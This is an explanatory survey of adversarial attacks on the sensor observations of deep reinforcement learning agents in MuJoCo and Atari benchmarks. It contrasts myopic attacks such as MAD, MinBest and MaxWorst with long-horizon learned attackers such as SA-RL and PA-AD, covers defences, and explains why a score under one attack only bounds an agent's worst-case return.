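# Myopic and long-horizon attackers in tests of robust reinforcement learning

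## How a trained agent is attacked and scored

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network, and a tiny, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can change its output a great deal. For an agent that steers a car or a robot, the input is a stream of sensor readings. Researchers therefore test agents by corrupting the readings slightly and measuring how much reward the agent still earns. An agent that keeps scoring well is called "robust".

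How strongly a test supports calling an agent robust depends on how the attacker picks its corruptions. A myopic attacker picks each change for its effect on the agent's current decision. A long-horizon attacker considers the effect on everything that follows, including its own later changes, so it may do less damage now to cause a fall fifty steps later. An agent that looks safe against a myopic attacker can therefore fail completely against a long-horizon one.

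### Reward, return and value

In Walker2d, for example, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk forward. At each time step, its *state* is a list of 17 numbers, mostly joint angles and speeds. Its *action* is a set of torques, one for each joint motor. The *reward* for the time step is roughly the forward speed, plus a small bonus for staying upright and minus a small penalty for effort. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 time steps.

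The *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action. During training it includes some randomness so that the agent tries new things. At test time the agent usually runs without the randomness, as *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, which papers report as the score. Training mostly uses a discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value.

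Two further quantities come up constantly. The *value function* gives the discounted return that a policy can expect from a state onwards:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The *Q function*, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy after that. Suppose the walker lunges in mid-stride. The lunge raises its speed, so the reward for this step is high. But if the lunge also tips the torso too far to recover, the Q value is low, because the robot will soon fall and stop earning reward. Attackers differ largely in whether they target the reward for one step or the Q value, which also counts later steps.

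### What the attacker may change

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the test the form that most later work follows. The trained agent, now the *victim*, has a frozen policy. Each step then runs like this:

1. The simulator holds the true state $s_t$.
2. The attacker reads $s_t$ and produces an altered version $\hat s_t$.
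3. The victim receives only $\hat s_t$ and chooses its action from that.
4. The simulator applies the action to the true state $s_t$, pays out the reward and moves on to $s_{t+1}$.

The attacker alters the robot's observations, not the robot itself. Liang and colleagues give the example of someone tampering with a car's GPS signal or camera image. The road doesn't change, so the harm comes entirely from what the car does in response.

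A limit on the size of the change keeps the problem from being trivial. In nearly all of this work the limit is

$$\|\hat s_t-s_t\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

which means that no single coordinate may move by more than ε, the *budget*. All the coordinates may move at once, though, and the budget is not a stock that runs down. An attacker that uses it in full at step 10 has it in full again at step 11. Over a complete Walker2d episode that allows 17,000 altered numbers.

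In robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues measure the budget ε on normalised states, which puts joint angles and joint speeds on a common scale. A budget of 0.05 is then roughly a twentieth of a coordinate's typical variation.

Attackers differ in what they need to know. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker with full access to the victim's network but no model of the simulator. The attacker in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) needs only to run the victim many times, without access to the network's internals. In either case, a fixed attacker and a frozen victim together form a new policy in the same simulator, which does in state s what the victim would have done in $\hat s$. The return of this policy is the return under attack. The *worst-case return* is the lowest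 expected return that any attacker within the budget can force, and an attacker that achieves it is an optimal attacker.

### Other things called robustness

The term "robust reinforcement learning" also covers several different problems, and results do not transfer between them. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attack on an agent: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) mainly distinguishes attacks on what the agent observes from attacks on how the environment behaves.

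Changing the physics can mean giving the walker a heavier leg or a slippery floor. The victim's observations stay accurate, but its policy no longer suits the environment. An attack on the actions also leaves the observations accurate, but makes the motor deliver a different torque from the one the victim chose. In poisoning, someone tampers with the rewards or the data during training so that the agent learns the wrong policy. The observation attacks in the standard test happen after training, and the literature calls them evasion or test-time attacks.

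False observations are also harder to defend against than changes to the physics, as Zhang and colleagues explain in their 2021 paper. When a fixed opponent pushes the robot around, the agent still knows the true state, so it faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If a fixed attacker falsifies the readings instead, the agent doesn't know the state, and its best response generally depends on past readings and actions. Some defended agents therefore use a recurrent network as memory.

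### The two test beds

Most experiments use either MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a standard set of robot tasks, or Atari video games. The table lists the four MuJoCo tasks that recur, with the budgets and clean returns (returns with no attacker) from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues. The agents in the last column had no defence and were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for these tasks.

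| Task | Numbers in one observation | Usual budget ε | Clean return without a defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 |
| HalfCheetah (flat two-legged runner) | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 |
| Ant (four legs) | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 |

These budgets are conventions, and some papers depart from them. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) reports a Hopper comparison at 0.15, twice the usual budget. Scores at different budgets are not comparable, even on the same task.

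In Atari games the observation is the screen image, which researchers usually shrink to 84 by 84 pixels, or about 7,000 numbers per frame, and scale so that brightness runs from 0 to 1. The usual budget of 1/255 is then one step on a screen's 256-level brightness scale. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) go up to 5/255 in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. Sun and colleagues use budgets from 0.005 down to 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness step, against undefended agents.

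The two test beds also differ in how a perturbation takes effect. An Atari agent chooses from at most 18 joystick moves. The common deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q value for each move and picks the move with the highest, so a perturbation has no effect unless it changes which move ranks first. A MuJoCo agent outputs continuous torques, so almost any perturbation changes its action slightly.

### From episodes to a score

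Scores vary from episode to episode, so papers report an average, commonly over 50 episodes in MuJoCo. Oikarinen and colleagues use 20 runs for Atari, and Sun and colleagues use 1,000. The figure after the "±" is usually the standard deviation between episodes, but Oikarinen and colleagues report the standard error of the mean, which is about seven times smaller for 50 episodes. This difference alone makes their results look steadier than other papers' results.

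Two agents trained with the same algorithm and settings can differ widely in how well they withstand attack, and averaging over episodes does not remove this variation. For their 2021 comparison of defences, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per set-up, attacked all of them and reported the results of the one with median robustness.

A score under attack can exceed the clean score. In the same paper, a defended Walker2d agent earns 4,487 points without an attack and 4,867 with random noise added to its readings. Oikarinen and colleagues saw similar rises in Atari games. They explain that their attack only tries to change the victim's action, and because the original action was not always the best one, the new action is sometimes better.

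### The defences that recur

Nine defences appear again and again in this literature. Two of them smooth the policy, so that similar observations lead to similar actions:

- SA-PPO (SA for state-adversarial), from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, adds a training penalty for the largest change in the policy's output that any allowed perturbation could cause. Later papers also call it SA-Reg.
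- RADIAL (robust adversarial loss), by Oikarinen and colleagues, computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs across all allowed perturbations and trains on the worst loss consistent with those limits.

Smoothing has a gap that Liang and colleagues illustrate with two routes home, one of which skirts a bomb. Both routes are equally good without an attacker. On the risky one a very small change of action is enough for disaster, so an agent may need a safer route as well as a steadier network. One way to get it is to train against an attacker:

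- ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, trains the agent and an attacker in turns, each against the latest version of the other. Some papers call it SA-ATLA.
- PA-ATLA, by Sun and colleagues, keeps the alternation but uses an attacker that learns only which way to push the victim's action and leaves the matching perturbation to a separate calculation.

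The second agent costs extra simulation and computing time. Other methods avoid that by estimating the worst-case value directly:

- WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), by Liang and colleagues, trains an extra network to predict the Q value under the most damaging allowed perturbations, and steers the policy towards actions for which that value is high. It adds some smoothing as well.
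- Advis (adversarial importance sampling), by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, reweights the episodes that ordinary training has already collected, to estimate what a worst-case version of the policy would have earned.

RAD and ACoE are close relatives of this group, but they work with a loss where WocaR and Advis work with a value:

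- RAD (regret-based adversarial defence), from the 2023 paper by Belaire and colleagues, compares the reward an action would earn if the observation were true with the lowest reward it could earn in any nearby state, and minimises the sum of those gaps over the episode.
- ACoE (adversarial counterfactual error), by Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, minimises the difference between the return without an attacker and the return with one, using the agent's beliefs about which true state lies behind the observation.

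The last of the nine changes the test itself:

- Protected (pre-training non-dominated policies towards online adaptation), by Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, keeps a small set of policies, draws one at the start of each episode and shifts the odds towards those that have been scoring well.

The victim in that last case learns about its attacker between episodes. The 2024 paper on ACoE objects that this takes about 800 complete runs, so it can't help a car that crashes on the first run. A score for Protected after adaptation measures something different from a score for a fixed SA-PPO agent.

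### Four thousand points

Oikarinen and colleagues report 4,008 points for a RADIAL agent on HalfCheetah at a budget of 0.15. They used a single myopic attacker, which at each step looks for the perturbation that changes the victim's action most. Andam and colleagues trained their own RADIAL agents on a newer version of the same task and report 4,028 points at the same budget, the lowest score from a search with 2,328 trained attackers. The two scores are within half a per cent of each other, despite the much larger search behind the second.

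An agent's score under attack depends heavily on the attacker. On Ant, the PA-ATLA agent of Sun and colleagues earns 5,469 points with no attacker, 4,124 under one attack, and 2,986 under another with the same budget. Even the lowest score is only an upper estimate of the worst-case return, since an untried attacker might have reduced it further.

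## The worst-case return and the attackers that search for it

Let ν be the attacker's rule for turning the true state $s$ into an altered observation $\hat s$, and let B(s) be the set of observations that the budget allows in state s. The attacker is *admissible* if it always picks from B(s). If J(π, ν) is the expected return of the victim π under the attacker ν, the worst-case return is

$$J^*(\pi)=\min_{\nu\ \text{admissible}}J(\pi,\nu)$$

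Finding the attacker that minimizes the agent's return is itself an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and small problems of this kind can be solved exactly. On a grid of 100 cells with five allowed observations in each, there are 5^100 attackers, or roughly 10^70. That is too many to try one by one, but a laptop can find the best of them almost instantly.

### How the victim becomes part of the environment

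Since the victim's policy is frozen, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The victim and the simulator both follow fixed probabilities, and multiplying these gives the probability of each outcome for each observation the attacker might supply.

Zhang and colleagues proved this as a lemma in their 2020 paper. They construct a new Markov decision process (MDP), which is a problem where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action taken. The player in this new problem is the attacker:

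- The states are the true states of the original environment.
- The attacker's action is the altered observation $\hat s$.
- The probability of moving from s to s′ is $\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$, where p describes the original environment.
- The attacker's expected reward is minus the victim's: $\hat R(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,R(s,a)$.
- The discount factor stays the same.

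Suppose the walker can either take a steady step or lunge and fall. In some state, the victim lunges 1 per cent of the time with accurate readings and 30 per cent of the time with the readings $\hat s$. In the attacker's problem, $\hat s$ is then an action with a 30 per cent chance of causing a fall, and the attacker doesn't need to know why the victim reacts this way.

The lemma enforces the budget through the attacker's reward. The attacker may present any state as the observation, but it receives a large negative reward C for choosing one outside B(s). C must be low enough that leaving B(s) once never benefits the attacker, even if everything afterwards goes as well as possible for it. If the victim's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, an attacker that stays within the budget gets a total reward of at least −100, so any C below −100 is enough.

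People trained attackers against fixed victims before anyone proved the lemma. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to add perturbations that minimise a fixed victim's expected return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used the same merging step in a two-player game, where the attacker controls the victim's opponent instead of tampering with the victim's sensors. Once the victim's policy is frozen, the game becomes a single-player MDP that the attacker has to solve.

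The construction also extends to other kinds of tampering. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, allow an attacker to alter the state, the observation, the action and the reward. They split each time step into four smaller ones, and the attacker can tamper once in each. The attacker's state then has to include what has happened so far in the current time step, but nothing from earlier time steps.

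### The optimal attacker

Every finite MDP with a discount factor below 1 has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The attacker's problem is such an MDP, so there is a deterministic attacker that does the most damage possible from every starting state.

Zhang and colleagues analyzed only attackers that look at just the current state, and left the others to future work. The result of McMahan and colleagues shows that the strongest attacker doesn't need a memory either when the victim is fixed and has none, because no attack does better than the best deterministic attack that looks only at the current state.

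The optimal attacker obeys a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. Write $\underline V(s)$ for the discounted return that the victim can expect from s when the optimal attacker is at work. Then

$$\underline V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\underline V(s')\Big]$$

The bracket is the reward for an action plus the discounted value of the next state. The attacker averages the bracket over the actions the victim might take after seeing $\hat s$, and picks the $\hat s$ with the lowest average.

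Suppose one allowed observation makes the walker stand still and another makes it lunge. Standing still earns 0 now and leads to a state worth 38, so its return is 0 + 0.99 × 38, or about 37.6. Lunging earns 3 now and leads to a state worth 5, so its return is about 8. The optimal attacker causes the lunge because its return is lower. An attacker that minimized only the next reward would make the walker stand still, and the walker would then walk on.

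The value $\underline V(s')$ on the right already assumes that the attacks continue, which is what makes this a long-horizon attacker.

Zhang and colleagues also give a procedure for solving the equation. It starts with a value of 0 for every state, computes the right-hand side for each state in turn, stores the result as the new value, and repeats until the values stop changing. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps are enough to reduce that error a hundredfold.

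The procedure has to visit every state and try every allowed observation, so it is impractical for the usual test beds. Dividing each of the 17 numbers in a Walker2d state into ten levels would give 10^17 states. McMahan and colleagues prove that an attacker can solve its problem in time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of sensors. For a robot or a video game, the attacker therefore has to learn from experience, as the victim did.

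When observations are continuous, an exact minimum also requires some technical conditions. If these fail, attackers can still get arbitrarily close to the greatest lower bound on the return, which then replaces the minimum.

### A perfect agent in a grid of traps

These attacks can succeed even against an agent that doesn't use a neural network. Zhang and colleagues gave an example in their 2021 paper, in which an agent moves around a small grid. Reaching the target earns +1 and ends the game, and entering a trap earns -1. The agent's policy is a table with one entry per cell, computed by an exact algorithm, so every entry is correct. Without an attacker, the agent walks to the target and earns +1.

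The attacker may report any of the four neighbouring cells instead of the true one. The agent then looks up the reported cell and makes a move that would be right there. Zhang and colleagues solve the attacker's MDP for this agent, and the resulting attacker repeatedly leads it into a trap, so it never reaches the target. They give the agent's reward as minus infinity, which must refer to the undiscounted total, because losing a point at every step forever adds up to only −10 at their discount factor of 0.9.

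They conclude that a policy can itself be fragile, in this case because neighbouring states call for very different moves. Smoothing a network doesn't help here, because the agent on the grid has no network and its policy is already optimal when observations are accurate.

The example also shows why the attacker needs to plan. An agent on a grid can usually recover from one wrong move in a step or two. The damage comes from a sequence of reports that brings the agent to a trap and keeps it there.

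### Why each attack gives only an upper bound

By definition, the worst-case return is the lowest value of J(π, ν) over all admissible attackers. No single attacker can produce a lower one:

$$J(\pi,\nu)\ \ge\ J^*(\pi)\qquad\text{for every admissible }\nu$$

The expected return under any one attack is an upper bound on the worst-case return, and so is the lowest such return across an attack suite. Adding an attacker to the suite can lower this bound but can't raise it. The clean return is also an upper bound, since an attacker can leave the observations unchanged.

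Losing most of its return under one admissible attack therefore proves that an agent's worst-case return is at least that bad, but keeping most of it doesn't prove that the agent is robust, because the worst-case return may be anywhere below the score. Scores under the same attack can also rank two agents wrongly. If agent A scores 4,000 and agent B scores 3,000, A's worst-case return could still be lower, because the attack may be close to optimal against B but far from optimal against A.

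The inequality is exact only for expected returns, but papers report averages over episodes. For one defended Walker2d agent in the 2021 paper, the standard error of such an average is about 160 points. The lowest of many such averages is partly due to luck, so the score from a large suite of attackers can be slightly below the true expected return under the attacker that produced it.

A similar mismatch arises because the lemma and the Bellman equation concern the discounted return, while papers usually report undiscounted totals. The inequality holds for either return, as long as both sides use the same one. But an attacker that exactly minimises the discounted return may leave the undiscounted total slightly above its minimum.

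### Four premises

The argument against judging an agent by myopic attacks alone has four premises:

1. A claim that an agent is robust within a budget covers every attacker within that budget.
2. The return under one attacker is only an upper bound on the worst-case return.
3. Myopic attackers are not optimal in general.
4. The gap between myopic attackers and better ones is large in practice.

If all four hold, a high score against myopic attackers is weak evidence of robustness.

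Whether premise 1 holds depends on what the person claiming robustness means by it. An engineer who worries only about ordinary sensor noise can reject the premise and test with random noise, but should then claim robustness to noise and not to attacks. Premise 2 follows from the definition of the worst-case return. Sun and colleagues prove premise 3 by constructing small environments in which greedy attacks miss the optimum.

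Only experiments can establish premise 4. Without it the argument would be valid but unimportant, since a bound that is 2 per cent too high is still a good estimate. The gap can be far larger. In the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, an undefended Ant agent scores 1,759 points under a myopic attack and −872 under a learned one.

Premise 2 also applies to long-horizon attackers, and a badly trained one may give a very loose bound. But when an attacker solves the MDP described above, the minimum of its objective is the worst-case return, so better training can in principle lower its bound to that value. A myopic attacker minimises a different objective, so it can leave a gap even if it optimises that objective perfectly.

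### SA-RL: learning the perturbation directly

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues turned their lemma into a practical attack, which later papers call SA-RL. A neural network plays the attacker, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it. Their version runs as follows:

1. The attacker's network reads the true state s and outputs a probability distribution over perturbation vectors. The algorithm draws one vector, Δ, with one number for each number in the observation.
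2. It adds Δ to s and clips the result, so that no coordinate differs from its true value by more than ε. The clipped result is $\hat s$.
3. The victim receives $\hat s$ and chooses an action. The simulator applies the action to the true state and returns the victim's reward r and the next state s′.
4. The algorithm stores s, Δ, −r and s′.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO adjusts the attacker's network so that perturbations followed by a high total of −r become more likely.
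6. The updated attacker collects a new batch, and the cycle continues for a fixed number of rounds.

Clipping keeps the attacker's perturbations within the budget, so it replaces the penalty C from the lemma. Each perturbation affects the simulated robot's later states, so the attacker learns about delayed damage in the same way that the victim learned about delayed rewards.

The attack is "black-box", meaning that it doesn't use the victim's internals, so it works equally well if the victim is a table or a hand-written controller. It does require the true state, the victim's reward and a great many episodes with the victim. Those episodes are easy to run in a simulator, but on a physical robot they would involve thousands of falls.

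Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks in the name of their attack. By the lemma, the best policy of the attacker's MDP is an optimal attacker, but PPO may not find it, and the result depends on settings that suit some victims and not others. They therefore train about 100 to 200 attackers against each victim and report the lowest return. The attackers differ in their networks' learning rates, whether those rates decline during training, and whether they get a small bonus for random choices to encourage exploration. For victims trained without an attacker, the attackers' learning rates range from 0.3 to 3 times those used to train the victim.

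### PA-AD: learning only which way to push

SA-RL has to choose a number for every coordinate of the observation. This is manageable in Hopper, where an observation has 11 coordinates. An Atari agent usually receives the last four frames, which contain 28,224 numbers, and the attacker has to learn by trial and error which combinations of them do damage.

Most of this effort is wasted, because all those images can lead to at most 18 different moves. Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), therefore divides the attack between two components. A *director*, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses which way to push the victim's action. An *actor* then calculates a perturbation that produces the push, without any learning of its own.

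The details depend on how the victim chooses its actions. If it always takes the move that its network ranks highest, the director simply names a target move. The actor then looks for the allowed observation that gives the target the largest lead over every other move:

$$g(\hat a,s)=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\Big[\pi(\hat a\mid\hat s)-\max_{a\ne\hat a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big]$$

Here $\hat a$ is the target, and $\pi(a\mid\hat s)$ is the score the network gives to move $a$. If some allowed observation makes the victim choose the target, the lead is positive there, so the largest lead is also positive and an exact actor succeeds. If none does, the victim makes another move, and the director learns that the actor cannot force this target.

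For a victim that draws its moves from a probability distribution, the director outputs a direction in which to shift the probabilities. The direction has one number per move, and these numbers sum to zero because probability added to one move has to come from the others. The actor looks for the observation that shifts the distribution as far as possible in exactly this direction.

The attacker can safely push as far as possible because of a property of value functions. If the victim's action probabilities shift along a straight line in one state and its behaviour stays fixed in every other state, the values of all states either fall together, rise together or stay constant. So if a small shift in some direction harms the victim, a larger one in the same direction does at least as much harm. Sun and colleagues use this to prove that at least one optimal attack always pushes to the budget's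 limit. The director therefore only has to choose the direction of the push.

In MuJoCo the director names a set of target torques, and the actor looks for the observation that brings the victim's output closest to them. One step of training then looks like this:

1. The director reads the true state and outputs a target or a direction.
2. The actor uses the gradient of the victim's network to compute a perturbation within the budget.
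3. The victim acts on the altered observation, and the simulator returns a reward and the next state.
4. The director stores the state, its own output, minus the victim's reward and the next state, and updates its policy with any standard algorithm.

Against undefended victims, the actor takes a single gradient step, which moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction helps the attack. Against robustly trained Atari agents, whose moves are harder to change, Sun and colleagues use 30 smaller steps. The director does all the planning. The actor considers only the current decision, so by itself it would be a myopic attacker.

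The next table compares what the two methods must learn to choose at each step. The PA-AD figures are for victims that don't randomise.

| Task | SA-RL chooses | The director in PA-AD chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 3 torques |
| Walker2d | 17 numbers | 6 torques |
| Ant | 111 numbers | 8 torques |
| Atari, four frames | 28,224 numbers | one of at most 18 moves |

The director has a smaller choice to make, but its input is still the full image or the full list of sensor values. PA-AD also cannot be used as a black-box attack, because the actor needs the gradients of the victim's network. This is not an obstacle for developers testing their own agent.

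### What the optimality theorem assumes

Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director and the actor together form an optimal attacker, for any budget. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the victim's policy is fixed, is known to the attacker, and depends only on the current observation. It also assumes that the actor solves its optimisation problem exactly and that the director finds the best policy of its MDP.

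The last two conditions fail in practice. Finding the best perturbation for a neural network is hard, and one gradient step solves the problem only approximately. For victims that randomise, Sun and colleagues also loosen the requirement that the shift point in exactly the chosen direction, so their actor maximises the size of the shift plus a term for how well its direction matches. A director trained by deep reinforcement learning can also get stuck in a mediocre policy, as an SA-RL attacker can. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee concerns the formulation and not what a training run produces. The proofs assume a finite setting, which excludes the torque version for MuJoCo, so the support for that version comes from experiments.

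Sun and colleagues argue that the approximations in the actor matter less than the size of the problem that the learner faces. A small test in MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, supports them. The state consists of two numbers, and the lowest possible score is −200. With the same amount of training, PA-AD lowered the victim's score to −199.45, and SA-RL only to −128. The observation is too small for its size to explain the difference. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the sparse rewards, which give an attacker little to learn from until it finds a perturbation that works. PA-AD always perturbs to the limit, so it has far fewer weak perturbations to try.

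### Victims with memory

The lemma and the theorem about PA-AD both concern a victim that reacts only to its current observation. Some defended agents use a recurrent network, which carries a memory m from one step to the next. The next action then depends on the true state, the perturbation and m, so the attacker can no longer predict the effect of a perturbation from the true state alone.

The merging step still works if the attacker's state becomes the pair (s, m). This pair and the altered observation determine the probabilities of the victim's action, its next memory and the next true state. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary MDP again, and an optimal attacker exists under the same conditions as before, but it has to track the victim's memory. Zhang and colleagues use recurrent victims with 64 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which pass 128 numbers from step to step. For Hopper,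 this increases the attacker's state from 11 numbers to 139.

They deal with this by giving the attacker its own recurrent network whenever the victim has one. The attacker can't read the victim's memory directly, but it has seen every true state so far and its own perturbations determined what the victim saw, so in principle it can work out what the memory contains. An attacker without memory is still admissible against a recurrent victim, and its score is still a valid upper bound on the worst-case return, but it may not be able to reach that return however well it is trained.

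If the victim has memory, a perturbation changes its current action and can also mislead it later, even at a step where the readings are accurate. In a small example in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) expect an attacker facing a victim without memory to concentrate its false reports on the states where a wrong action is harmful. A victim with memory could use an accurate report from a harmless state to infer where it will be next, so the attacker has a reason to lie in the harmless state too, although the lie does no damage at the time.

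Atari agents that receive four frames at once are a borderline case. They count as memoryless if the attacker may alter all four frames afresh at every step. If the attacker can alter only the newest frame, it has to keep track of how it altered the three older ones. The Protected defence of Liu and colleagues depends more heavily on memory, because it changes the probability of choosing each of its policies from one episode to the next. An optimal attacker would therefore have to plan across the whole series of episodes.

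Memory can help the victim considerably. On the grid with the traps, Zhang and colleagues froze the attacker and computed a policy with eight memory states that collects almost the full reward despite the false reports. The policy earns this return against that one attacker, so by the inequality above, the return is an upper bound on the policy's worst-case return. An attacker trained against the new policy might reduce the return much further.

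Finding the best victim against an optimal attacker is far harder than attacking a fixed victim. McMahan and colleagues prove that even an approximate solution is NP-hard in general when the attacker can alter observations, so no known method is fast in all cases. There may also be no single best victim. In a three-state example from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, a victim that always takes the same action has a worst-case value of 0 from one starting state and 100 from the other two, while a victim that flips a coin has 50 from all three. No policy without memory is best from every starting state, and Kaplowitz and colleagues have proved the same for policies with memory. The starting state can therefore determine which of two victims has the higher worst-case return.

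## What makes an attacker myopic

Most attacks on an agent's observations have the same form. In each state s, the attacker gives every allowed observation a score f(s, ŝ) and shows the victim the one with the lowest score:

$$\nu(s)=\arg\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}f(s,\hat s)$$

The optimal attacker has this form too. From the Bellman equation for the worst-case return, its score is

$$f^*(s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,\underline Q(s,a),\qquad \underline Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\underline V(s')$$

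Here $\underline Q(s,a)$ is the return the victim can expect after action $a$ if the optimal attacks continue from the next state onwards. So an attacker is myopic if its score leaves out later attacks, and deciding one step at a time doesn't by itself make it myopic.

Attackers can be myopic to different degrees. Some ignore reward and only try to change the victim's decision. Others count all the reward up to the end of the episode, but calculate it as if the attack stopped after the current step.

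### Attacks that only change the decision

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took a method from image classification, where an attacker makes the correct label less likely, and used it to make the victim's preferred action less likely. Sun and colleagues call this objective MinBest:

$$f(s,\hat s)=\pi(a^+\mid\hat s),\qquad a^+=\arg\max_a\pi(a\mid s)$$

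The action $a^+$ is the one the victim is most likely to take when its readings are accurate. The attacker looks for the reading that makes $a^+$ least likely and ignores what the victim does instead. Huang and colleagues assume that $a^+$ is the right action, since the victim is well trained.

To find the perturbation they use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the network as linear near s and moves every coordinate by the full budget:

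$$\hat s=s+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s)\big),\qquad J(s)=-\log\pi(a^+\mid s)$$

Attacking a DQN agent takes an extra step because the agent always takes the move with the highest Q value, so its action probabilities are 0 or 1 and the gradient is zero for almost every input. Huang and colleagues therefore convert the Q values into smooth probabilities, only to compute the attack. In many of their tests on four Atari games, attacks with a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, cut the agent's return by half or more.

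The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, looks for the reading that changes the victim's behaviour most. Sun and colleagues call the same objective MaxDiff:

$$f(s,\hat s)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In robot tasks the victim usually draws its torques from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed covariance matrix Σ. The attacker then maximises

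$$\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)$$

This is the squared change in the torques, with more weight on torques that the victim normally varies little. A plain gradient search can't start from the true state, because the change and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding random noise to the search.

They motivate MAD with a theorem that bounds the damage any attacker can do:

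$$\max_s\big[V^\pi(s)-\underline V(s)\big]\le\alpha\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no overlap, and $\alpha=2\,[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]\max|R|$. By this theorem, an attacker that can barely change the victim's behaviour can't do much damage. But MAD relies on something like the converse, that the biggest change does the most damage, which the theorem doesn't imply. The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, while no two values can differ by more than 200. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.01.

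### Attacks that use the victim's Q function

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, object that making the best action less likely needn't make a bad one more likely. A wrong label is simply wrong, they argue, whereas an agent has a worst action: the one with the lowest Q value. Their attack makes that action as likely as possible. Sun and colleagues call it MaxWorst:

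$$f(s,\hat s)=-\pi(a^-\mid\hat s),\qquad a^-=\arg\min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Pattanaik and colleagues prove that their loss function yields an "optimal" attack. However, they define an attack by its effect on the probability of the worst action in the current state, so the theorem doesn't concern the return over the episode.

MaxWorst can also fail within a single step. Suppose that the victim has three moves, worth 10, 4 and 0, and that no allowed reading makes it choose the last. An attacker that aims only for the move worth 0 may leave the victim with 10 when it could have forced 4. The MinQ attack, also called the critic attack, avoids this by minimising the expected Q value:

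$$f(s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The simplest attack in the paper by Pattanaik and colleagues needs no gradients. It draws several random perturbations, computes the action the victim would take after each, looks up the Q value of that action in the true state, and keeps the perturbation whose action has the lowest value.

That last lookup should use the true state, because the action takes effect there. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient version by Pattanaik and colleagues evaluated Q at the altered state instead, and that correcting this improved the attack.

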